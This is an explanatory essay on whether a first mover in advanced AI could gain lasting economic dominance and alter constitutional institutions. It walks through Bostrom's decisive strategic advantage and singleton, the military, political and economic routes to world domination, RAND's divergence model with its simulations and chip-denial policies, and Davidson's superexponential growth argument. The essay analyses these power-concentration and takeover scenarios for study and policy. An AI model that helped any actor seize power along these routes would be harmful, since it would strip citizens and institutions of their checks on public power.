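# Concentration of power from a first mover in advanced AI: economic dominance and constitutional institutions

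## The question and its terms

Concentration of power from a first mover in advanced AI is a possible future in which one state, firm or bloc (the first mover) builds AI far more advanced than anyone else's, becomes much richer than its rivals, and then changes how government works. The argument combines an economic claim with a constitutional one. The economic claim is that a lead in advanced AI, perhaps a short one, becomes lasting economic dominance. The constitutional claim is that dominance on this scale changes the institutions through which a country allocates and limits public power.

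Either claim can be false while the other is true. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* reports a common objection to the economic claim, which is that sudden jumps in technology are rare and one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. On this view, trade and theft also spread the project's innovations, and weaker rivals form coalitions against it. If this is right, the first mover does well for a few years but does not become dominant. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, likewise lists "not much" among the possible results, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors catch up, and governments cope.

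The constitutional claim can be false even if the economic one is true. A country might earn most of the world's income while its courts, elections and legislature go on as before. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentrated influence does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and an argument for that outcome has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Constitutional change can also happen without economic dominance. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, treats the seizure of institutions with AI as a separate danger from the effects of wealth. An official who controlled a loyal force of military AI systems could overthrow the government of a country with an ordinary economy.

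### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every economically valuable task a human can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets a lower bar of performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The difference matters for economics because the owner of a system that excels at desk work but cannot do physical work would still depend on people to build factories and power stations.

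Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI already has this kind of advantage in chess, where a program on an ordinary phone beats the world champion. A superintelligent system would have a similar advantage in contract law, drug design and election campaigning as well.

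An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research, and the resulting progress speeds it up further. In a mild version, progress compounds at a fixed rate, like interest in a savings account; in a stronger version, the rate also rises as AI improves. In Bostrom's simple model, a system's rate of improvement equals the effort spent on improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the system does all the work itself, so that effort equals its own intelligence *I*, and difficulty stays at a constant *k*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, which gives ordinary exponential growth, *I* = *Ae*^(*t*/*k*).

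If difficulty falls as capability rises, the same equation gives much faster growth. Bostrom takes a system that had doubled in capability every 18 months under steady human effort, and counts from the point when the system contributes as much to the work as its developers do. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months capability has grown a thousandfold. He offers these cases as illustrations. Nearly all of the result comes from the assumption about difficulty, and nobody knows how difficulty behaves in the range that matters.

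First-mover advantage is an initial, time-limited lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. Such a lead may matter less than it seems to. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries are also competing over net benefits, the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A careless country in the lead could do badly by that measure.

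Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the leader to others by purchase, imitation, leaks or theft. For example, a competitor might buy the design, work it out by studying the product, or hire someone who helped build it.

Constitutional institutions are the bodies and rules that allocate and limit public power, such as legislatures, courts, elections, executives, federal divisions and rights. For example, a mayor cannot spend money until the town council votes a budget, and a judge can stop him if he tries. These institutions can change without any amendment to their text. If the council still votes every year but nobody outside one company can check the budget, the council has lost much of its function.

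### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the best-known account of what a first mover might gain. He calls a project's lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether a project gains such a lead depends heavily on how quickly AI advances from human level to superintelligence. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it takes decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

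In the intermediate case, a modest lead in time can become an enormous lead in capability even though the two projects overlap. Suppose the passage to superintelligence takes a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Suppose also that progress is slow for the first nine months, until the system does most of the work of improving itself, and that the last stretch takes only three. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12. The follower, which began in month 6, reaches the point of rapid self-improvement only in month 15, so the enormous lead lasts at least three months.

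In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale objects that Bostrom wrote before large language models set the pattern of AI development. Extrapolation from those models suggests a takeoff lasting months to years, with several concurrent projects, which makes a decisive advantage less likely. Such an advantage is still possible, because Bostrom's twelve-month example already assumes a takeoff of that length. The outcome depends on how much of the acceleration comes at the end and whether the follower can copy the leader's results before then.

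A decisive advantage might lead to a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would qualify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses terms from international relations to describe how a decisive advantage could move the world from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. But the holder of a decisive advantage might decline to rule the world, and a singleton could come about by treaty without anyone having such an advantage.

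A leader in AI could pursue domination by three routes, which require different resources. The military route is to disarm rivals or make their resistance pointless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the case for it most strongly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a country behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can compensate elsewhere, but that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, and so an advantage in every field at once. However, pimpale points out that new weapons also require energy, physical experiments and integration into existing forces, and that a victim with a few surviving nuclear missiles could still do too much damage in retaliation for an attack to be worthwhile.

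On the political route, others give way without a fight. A superintelligent propaganda campaign might persuade them, or they might sign an enforceable treaty that puts all advanced AI under one joint project, whose leadership would then hold the advantage.

On the economic route, the leader's output and income grow until others depend on it or can no longer matter. But wealth needs protection, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book. He thought it considerably more likely that an economically dominant firm would lose its assets to force than that it would start taking the world's resources unpunished. A state can turn income into an army, so the same share of world output gives a government more power than it gives a company.

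Bostrom also distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the intent to do so. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and it may have had the means to stop every other country from becoming one. Instead, it proposed placing nuclear technology under an international agency in the Baruch plan of 1946, which Stalin rejected. Human organisations have several reasons for such restraint. They rarely stake everything on a gamble, and conspirators have cause to fear one another, because if sixty people out of a hundred can seize power from the rest, thirty-five of those sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. The lives and money that domination would take are another deterrent, but a weaker one as the advantage grows. A government that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone would be much more tempted to do it.

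pimpale would fold intent into the definition and count an advantage as decisive only if its holder has the "plausible political will" to use it. A weapon that kills 99 percent of humanity might then be decisive for a terrorist group and useless to a democracy. This is sensible for a military planner who wants to know which threats are real. For constitutional questions the older separation works better. Officials change, and a new president inherits the capacity that a restrained predecessor left unused, but not the restraint.

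### Four kinds of economic lead

The economic claim is weaker than a claim of world domination, but "dominance" is still a loose word. Writers use it to mean a large market share, a large income gap, a gap that keeps widening, or a gap that rivals can no longer reverse. Only the last of these is durable in the sense the argument requires.

Suppose a firm sells 80 percent of the sandwiches in an office district where anyone can rent a kitchen and start selling. It sells 8,000 a day at $4.20 each, and each costs $4.00 to make, so despite its large market share it earns a modest profit of $1,600 a day. If it raises the price to $6.00, a newcomer will offer the same sandwich for $5.00 and take the customers. The firm's lead over its rivals need not grow, and they can close it within weeks.

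Now suppose the firm takes a long lease on every kitchen in the district. It still sells 80 percent of the sandwiches, but competitors can no longer enter, so it can charge as much as the office workers are willing to pay. Market shares don't show this control over entry. In AI, the equivalent of the kitchens is chips, electricity, data, skilled researchers and access to the models themselves.

A widening absolute gap can also mislead, by making a temporary lead look permanent. Suppose one country has an income of 200 that grows at 2 percent a year, and another has an income of 100 that grows at 3 percent. After a year the incomes are 204 and 103, so the gap has grown from 100 to 101. The gap keeps growing for about thirty years, even though the poorer country is catching up in proportion the whole time. It draws level after about 71 years and then overtakes the richer country.

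According to 80,000 Hours, no country today produces more than a quarter of world output, and every company produces less than 1 percent. A first mover could gain a share many times larger than any company has today and still leave rivals able to recover. In a 2026 report titled "Decisive Economic Advantage", the American research organisation RAND uses that term only for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower cannot restore the balance.

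### Who the first mover could be

The first mover could be a state, a firm, a firm under state direction or an alliance of states. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) notes that private companies currently play a leading part in advancing the frontier. Which kind of actor arrives first matters for a constitution because existing law binds each kind differently.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a de facto world government, because the company's own state has police, soldiers and the power to tax, and can watch the company and take it over by force. If the state failed to do so, the consequences for self-government would be severe. Company law exists to protect shareholders and creditors, and nobody has tested it as a way of governing political power. The AI might answer to a chief executive, or at best to a board and the largest investors, none of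 whom the public elected.

When a state is the first mover, it has the advantage that its constitution already applies to the people in charge, but its executive branch may command the systems that the courts and legislature are supposed to keep in check. Pressure from other countries may help, since they could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment unless they receive access. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) observe in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that a state that wins an AI race may not remain internally stable.

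A firm under state direction is harder to classify. Officials can use the company to do what public law would forbid them to do, and the company can use its position to influence official decisions. 80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a hypothetical American project in which the leading developer holds three of nine seats on the supervising council and also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. The state formally directs the firm, but in practice the council relies on the firm's systems for its information.

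An alliance spreads control among several governments, so that if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Forethought tentatively favours a coalition of democracies for this reason, under an interim agreement that the members must later renegotiate. Each country's voting weight would be fixed in advance, because a member could otherwise outvote everyone else by creating digital citizens. Each national parliament would give up decisions about the most powerful technology in its country to a joint body on which it has only a share of the votes.

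## When a temporary lead reinforces itself

A first mover's lead lasts only if something widens it faster than diffusion and rival investment close it. In February 2026 the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma published a mathematical model of how that could happen. He tracks the gap between two economies, a leader and a follower, over 20 years.

He is looking for a decisive economic advantage, a self-reinforcing lead that a follower cannot undo. In his model, the lead widens through feedback among AI capability, deployment and investment. The definition covers only the period that matters to strategists, and it makes an exception for a large outside shock. A leader with this advantage may still lack the military force to coerce anyone. The advantage also need not be permanent, since RAND allows that conditions can change and a rival can regain ground.

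### Output and the three gaps

Each economy in the model makes a single good from capital, human labour and AI labour. Its output is

Y = K^α · (X·L)^(1−α)

where K is ordinary capital such as factories and roads, X is the quality of technology, L is effective labour, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Effective labour is the human workforce plus the AI workforce, L = H + ηA, where η is the number of people one AI worker can replace. He lets η run from 1 to 16. The upper figure allows for an AI that works all 168 hours of the week against a person's 40, and that also gets four times as much done in each hour.

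The rest of the model deals in gaps between the leader and the follower. Each gap, written with a Δ, is the logarithm of a ratio. A log gap of 0 means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where Δκ is the gap in capital per person, Δx the gap in technology and Δz the gap in deployment. So a leader can be richer because it has more capital, because its AI is better, or because it puts AI to work more widely.

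AI deployment already differs between countries. Anthropic (2025) found that Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of population, while India's was 0.27 times, so use per person was about 17 times higher in Singapore. These figures cover one company's product, and chatbot use is only a rough guide to how much work AI does in an economy.

Three equations describe how fast the gaps change. A dot means change per year, and Δh is the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power supplies that run AI.

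Δẋ = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Δż = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δḣ = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start. They add to the three gaps for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade. For example, if φ is 0.5 for a year, the leader ends the year with technology about 65 percent better than the follower's, not counting any feedback.

The three λ terms describe how each gap affects its own growth. A negative λ means the gap shrinks on its own, because the follower imitates, buys or otherwise catches up. At λx = −0.14, a technology gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means the technology gap widens on its own because the leader uses its better AI to build still better AI, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

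The remaining parameters connect the gaps. β measures learning from use. A firm whose AI handles a million insurance claims will encounter errors that a rival handling a thousand never sees. The leader learns only from AI that it runs, so the first equation contains the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. ρ measures the effect of quality on adoption, since businesses use better systems more. μ measures the effect of income on hardware, since a richer country can build more data centres. τ measures how strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment.

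| Parameter | Range in the simulations | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research knowledge (lower end); estimates of automated AI research (upper end) |
| λz, deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | Smartphone adoption, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent |
| λh, hardware gap on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
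| μ, income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 | Current cloud spending (lower end); wartime-scale mobilisation (upper end) |
| β, deployment to technology | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ, technology to deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ, hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

No evidence supports the values of β and ρ, the parameters that matter most for the feedback between technology and deployment. RAND acknowledges this and therefore chose wide ranges for them.

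### The four cases

Sytsma divides the model into four cases according to how quickly capital adjusts and whether hardware limits deployment.

With fast capital, investors immediately build the offices and factories that the leader's higher productivity justifies. If both economies pay the same for capital, the capital gap and the income gap both equal Δx + Δz, so a leader that is twice as productive has twice the follower's income. With slow capital, the capital gap moves towards the income gap only as fast as old capital wears out, 7 to 12 percent a year. The same leader starts with 1.6 times the follower's income and approaches twice over many years.

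The leader can deploy as much AI as it wants unless hardware is the limiting factor. In that case, the deployment that counts toward output and learning can't exceed the available hardware, and Δh replaces Δz.

| | Slack hardware | Binding hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Case 1: technology and deployment feed each other, and income follows at once | Case 2: income pays for hardware, which permits more learning |
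| Slow capital | Case 3: the same feedback as Case 1, but income follows later | Case 4: the same loop as Case 2, with a delay in capital |

In Case 3, if the gaps in technology and deployment are growing, slow capital doesn't stop them, because capital doesn't appear in the equations for either. In Case 4, capital does affect the loop, because it affects the income that pays for hardware. But one of the conditions for stability is the same inequality as in Case 2, so if the leader diverges with fast capital because that inequality fails, it also diverges with slow capital.

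### Three routes to divergence

Once the head start has faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero, but a small gap remains. The central question in the model is whether that gap shrinks or grows.

In the simplest case of growth, technology reinforces itself (λx is above zero), and the technology gap grows at the rate λx even if nobody learns anything from deployment. Learning can only add to this growth. Because the range for λz is entirely negative, convergence is impossible when λx is positive.

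A gap can also grow when λx is negative, so that technology leaks steadily to the follower. On the deployment flywheel, better AI leads to wider use, and wider use leads to better AI. Suppose the leader holds a technology gap Δx and hardware is plentiful. The deployment gap then settles where adoption balances imitation, at Δz = ρΔx/|λz|. Putting this into the technology equation gives

Δẋ = (βρ/|λz| − |λx|)·Δx

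The gap grows if the bracket is positive, meaning βρ exceeds λxλz. Here βρ is the strength of the self-reinforcing feedback, and λxλz is the strength of the forces that slow it.

Reinvesting in hardware can reinforce a lead when hardware is the limiting factor. The leader spends part of its extra income on data centres, runs more AI in them, learns from it and earns still more. If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is Δx + Δh, so the hardware gap settles at Δh = μΔx/|λh + μ|. Substituting this into the technology equation, as before, shows that the lead grows when βμ exceeds λx(λh + μ). The leader needs to turn income into hardware, and hardware into better AI, faster than the follower can copy, but it doesn't need recursive self-improvement or an unlimited supply of chips.

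### What a hardware limit does

RAND illustrates the model with archetypes, each with its own parameter values. Those values and the equations above determine the long-run growth rate of the log gap. When hardware is slack and λx = λz = λ, the rate is λ + √(βρ), which for the flywheel archetype is −0.20 + √(0.9 × 0.9) = +0.70 a year. When hardware is binding and capital is fast, the rate is the larger solution r of (r − λx)(r − λh − μ) = βμ.

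| Archetype | λx | β | ρ | μ | Rate with slack hardware | Rate with binding hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | +0.70 | +0.15 |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | +0.14 | hardware does not stay scarce |

(In the first three rows λz and λh equal λx. In the last row both are −0.10, and μ lies above the range in the simulations.)

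These rates apply to the logarithm of the gap, so the ratio between the two economies grows faster and faster. At +0.70, the log gap doubles every year. A leader that starts 11 percent ahead is 22 percent ahead after one year, about five times ahead after four, and about 600 times ahead after six. No economy could build data centres that fast. In the flywheel archetype, the leader soon wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, and the rate falls to +0.15, which slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. The log gap then doubles about every four and a half years, and the same leader needs about 18 years to get five times ahead.

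In the stable-gap archetype, the log gap would grow at 13 percent a year with unlimited hardware, but with the hardware limit it shrinks at 2 percent a year. At that rate, nearly two-thirds of the gap remains after two decades, and closing half of it takes more than 30 years. The follower's government might not find such slow progress reassuring.

The follower's protection here is also fragile, because the leader can pay to remove the limit. If the leader in the stable-gap archetype raised its reinvestment μ from 0.05 to 0.07, βμ (0.014) would exceed λx(λh + μ) (0.012), and the gap would start to grow. A shortage of chips or electricity therefore holds a leader back only until money can fix it, and after that it hurts the poorer economy more.

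### The simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and drawing each parameter at random from its range, with all values equally likely. The runs covered the four lengths of head start, each with fast and with slow capital. He counted a run as extreme if the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. For comparison, Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, reported that incomes in the United States and Canada were more than 30 times those in countries such as Mali and Uganda. To go from equality to a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's each year.

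About 20 percent of the runs were convergent, meaning that the lead died away. Between 39 and 62 percent reached the hundredfold gap, depending on the head start and the speed of capital. In the rest, the gap was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold by year 20.

A longer head start barely changed the share of runs that converged, but it made a hundredfold gap, the extreme outcome, more common. With fast capital, 46 percent of runs reached that gap after a 3-month head start and 62 percent after a 24-month one; with slow capital, the figures were 39 and 58 percent. This is consistent with the equations, in which the head start determines how large the gap is when feedback takes over, and the feedback determines whether the gap then grows or shrinks.

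Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through hardware reinvestment and only two through the deployment flywheel. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap alone because, as in the archetype, deployment usually hits a hardware limit before the gap becomes extreme. Sytsma's summary for RAND gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. A few runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

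### What the follower could do about it

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could escape. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader's income was five times the follower's, and applied a policy from then until year 20.

One policy, full-stack denial, represents controls on advanced chips and restrictions on the supply chains the leader needs to expand. Its medium version cuts β and μ by 20 percent, raises τ by 40 percent, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The other, ecosystem containment, represents technical standards, procurement rules and platform restrictions that keep the leader's AI out of third countries. Its medium version cuts β by 10 percent and ρ by 20 percent, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

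| Policy from a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, with intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where the policy failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it sometimes delayed it. Strong denial delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in the explosion runs and 6.9 years in the others.

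RAND says the policies do poorly against an intelligence explosion because they mostly affect deployment and hardware, while the divergence starts earlier, in research. But the results also depend on the size of the policies' effects. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.50 in these simulations. A policy that slowed the leader's self-improvement by 0.30 would do much better in the same model, but the simulations can't show whether such a policy exists in practice.

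Sytsma concludes that early, mild action works better than late, forceful action. This is plausible for the explosion runs, where strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of cases when it began early, and the success rate fell quickly as the start moved later. The other runs support the conclusion less well. In those, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and tripling its strength at a fivefold gap raised the success rate from 30 to 93 percent. A country facing a leader that grows through hardware investment would therefore have reason to care about strength at least as much as timing.

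The 93 percent figure also seems to conflict with the definition of a decisive economic advantage, under which the follower can't restore the balance. In the mathematics, however, Sytsma identifies such an advantage by whether the gap grows without intervention, and intervention can stop some of these gaps from growing. The success rate is still less reassuring than it looks, because a follower counts as having avoided the worst even if it ends up 60 times poorer than the leader. The model also leaves out what denial would cost the follower, how the leader might retaliate, and whether an economy one-fifth the leader's size would control enough of the chip supply to attempt denial.

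### Why the shares are not probabilities

The "39 to 62 percent" figure depends mostly on the range of −0.30 to 0.50 for λx, so it should not be read as the chance of extreme dominance. Every value in that range is equally likely, so 62.5 percent of draws are positive, and every run with a positive λx diverges whatever the other parameters are. Most of the simulations therefore use a positive λx, although whether λx is positive is the most important point in dispute.

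The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative λx, and 82 of those (5 percent) did. Someone who accepts all the other ranges but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that technology is self-reinforcing (a positive λx) would therefore get about a 13 percent chance of a hundredfold gap. RAND presents the results as a map of possible outcomes and warns against using them as forecasts.

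The upper limit of λx is also weakly supported. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software improves as much every six months as it would from a doubling of computing power, a log growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated research makes this four times faster, which adds 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can. This gives 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.50. Studies of AI progress provide some support for the first fraction, but the second is a guess. If it were one-tenth instead of a quarter, the limit would be about 0.21.

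Sytsma's model also treats a temporary advantage as permanent. The calculation measures how much further ahead a leader with automated research would pull each year while its rival had none. In the technology equation, that is a steady addition to the gap, like φ, and it would end when the follower automated its own research. Sytsma instead enters it as λx, which is proportional to the existing gap and has no end date, so the lead grows for as long as the simulation runs.

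*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how countries could verify agreements to restrain AI, models research and copying separately. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through copying, which always closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. A fast enough leader can still stay ahead until it reaches the model's final milestone, because its research opens a new gap each month while the follower is closing the old one. The RAND model instead represents the balance between research and copying with a single number, λx. Its sign depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and how quickly rivals catch up, both of which need to be measured.

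Depending on the conditions, 16 to 38 percent of runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap. In these runs, the leader's average income after 20 years was only 1.3 times the follower's, a gap that is common between countries today. Nearly 80 percent of runs did diverge, but that figure combines these cases with hundredfold dominance.

### People, trade and catch-up

The production equation treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so each additional AI worker adds as much effective labour as the last. If some work still needs people, this assumption fails and adding more AI brings diminishing returns. RAND addresses this in an appendix with a version of the model in which substitution is imperfect. The degree of substitution is σ, which is infinite when AI and people are interchangeable. When σ is finite, feedback through deployment is weaker while humans still do much of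 the work, but it returns to full strength once AI dominates. In this model, imperfect substitution changes the size and timing of divergence but doesn't rule it out.

The reply works when σ is above 1. Suppose the leader has AI labour worth 1,000 people for every human worker and the follower has AI labour worth 10. The leader then has 91 times as much effective labour per head with perfect substitution, and about 61 times as much with σ = 2. But with σ = 0.5, where AI and people are complements, the leader's advantage is only about 10 percent, because human labour becomes the bottleneck and further AI adds almost nothing. So the reply doesn't cover an economy in which some essential work, such as repairing power lines or caring for patients, stays with people. Sytsma adopts perfect substitution because AGI, by definition, would leave no such work. The model therefore describes a world that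 already has full AGI, and is less informative about the years before that, when the lead would first open up.

Assuming a single good also leaves out another effect that slows the leader. When countries specialise and trade, fast growth lowers the price of what they sell. A country that doubles its output of cars has to sell each one abroad for less, so its income less than doubles, and its customers gain from the cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Ventura show that because of this effect, even a small amount of trade leads all countries to the same long-run growth rate, so rich countries stay richer but the gap stops widening. They estimate that when a country grows one percentage point faster through investment, its export prices fall by about 0.6 percentage points relative to its import prices.

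This brake disappears if foreign and domestic goods are perfect substitutes, as they are when the whole world makes one good. RAND acknowledges that trade could either widen or narrow the gaps in its model, and that a follower supplied with cheap AI products might have less reason to develop its own. The trade argument is also limited because Acemoglu and Ventura hold each country's relative technology fixed, whereas a first mover's would improve every year. A leader with AGI might also make at home much of what it now buys abroad, and would then depend less on export prices. Trade is a reason to expect slower divergence than in the simulations, at least while the leader still sells much of its output to others.

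Sytsma concedes in a note that the model's endless divergence depends on its linear form. A follower may catch up faster when it is further behind, because there is more to copy. If so, the gap grows large and then stops, at a size that depends on numbers nobody has measured. Suppose a technology gap reinforces itself at a rate of 0.10, and catch-up reduces this rate by 0.05 for every unit of log gap. Growth stops at a log gap of 2, where the leader's technology is about seven times better. If catch-up reduces the rate by only 0.02 per unit, growth stops at 5, where it is about 150 times better. A follower could hope to compete across the smaller gap but not the larger one.

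Being further behind does not always help a follower catch up. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares two accounts of how countries learn from a technological leader. In the first, copying adds more growth the further behind a country is, without limit. In the second, the added growth is limited because a country far behind may be unable to use the newest methods.

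The two accounts can give opposite results with the same starting growth rates. Suppose the leader's technology improves by 10 percent a year and the follower's own research gives it 2 percent. If copying adds 5 percentage points to the follower's growth when the leader is twice as advanced, 10 points when it is three times as advanced, and so on, the follower settles at 38 percent of the leader's level and then keeps pace. If copying can never add more than 5 points, the follower grows by at most 7 percent a year and falls further behind every year.

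Using data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, Benhabib and Spiegel found more support for the account with a ceiling. They estimated that in 1960 a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling to catch up with the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years, while most of the countries above it gained ground. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly.

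This history suggests that countries with a reasonably educated population tend to catch up, and most potential followers in AI are far above the schooling threshold. But copying advanced AI may also depend on hardware. A follower with excellent engineers but too few chips could understand everything the leader had done and still be unable to run the same systems at scale.

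## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

In the RAND model, a follower falls behind because the leader's gains in technology or hardware lead to further gains. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes a simpler way for a lead to widen. He argues that after AGI a larger economy might grow faster just because it is larger. The leader could eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. Davidson holds this view tentatively, and he sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

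### The argument from superexponential growth

Today, being large does not make a country's economy grow faster. Economies have doubled in size roughly every 30 years, and two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grew at the same rate, it would still be about eight times as large in a century.

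Davidson's first premise is that AGI, together with robots for physical work, would remove a long-standing limit on growth, the supply of workers. A company today can build a second factory but can't build the people to staff it. With AGI and robots, it could build the workforce too. Revenue from the factories' output would buy more chips and robots, which would produce more output.

This loop raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising. If technology stays the same, doubling the number of robots and factories doubles output, including the output of new robots and factories, so the economy grows at a constant percentage rate. A continually rising rate requires a second premise, that a larger economy also improves its technology faster, so each generation of machines builds the next one more quickly. With both premises, growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate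 rises as the economy gets larger.

History gives the idea some support. In an earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson noted that growth in world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, even though income per person in the leading countries has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. For most of that time, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AGI would restore it, because extra output would pay for more machines that could come up with ideas.

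The third premise is that each country follows this path alone, without trade or copying. Davidson then describes a country's output with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is starting output, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The equation comes from assuming that the growth rate is k times current output, or dY/dt = kY². Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1.

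| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% | 2.0% |

In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, when the denominator reaches zero. No real economy can do this, because energy and materials are finite and a machine takes time to build a copy of itself. The equation can therefore describe only the early part of the leader's growth. At some point growth stops accelerating, and the size of the lead depends on how fast growth has become by then.

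Davidson shows this with a second calculation. Suppose the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's and both grow at 3 percent. The leader is then about 14 years ahead, because the follower needs that long to reach the leader's present size. If both follow the same path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but the gap in size widens as growth speeds up. Once economies double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large as the follower. If growth instead peaked at a doubling every ten years, the same 14 years would leave the leader only 2.6 times as large. The argument depends on growth far faster than any large economy has ever had.

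A smaller lead might be enough for some purposes. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. That fits an economy that doubles every 30 years, but only if its size reflects its level of technology. A populous country can have twice the output of a small one while using older technology.

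### The need for half of world output

The most obvious objection is that countries trade. If Britain and the United States trade freely, each benefits from the other's machines and inventions, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If the countries that produce the other 75 percent formed a bloc, they would outgrow the United States, whose share of world output would shrink towards zero.

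Davidson concludes that the leading country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. With that share, it could do so even without trade, so it could insist on terms of trade that preserve its lead. A country with a quarter of world output couldn't reach half by negotiating better terms, because the others would do better without trade than it would.

The threshold of half of world output assumes that every country gets AGI at the same time. In the equation, the growth rate is k times size, so a country with 25 percent of world output could match the growth rate of the other 75 percent if better technology made its k three times as large. A first mover has better AI by definition, so it might be able to outgrow the rest of the world from well below half of world output, for as long as the others lack comparable systems.

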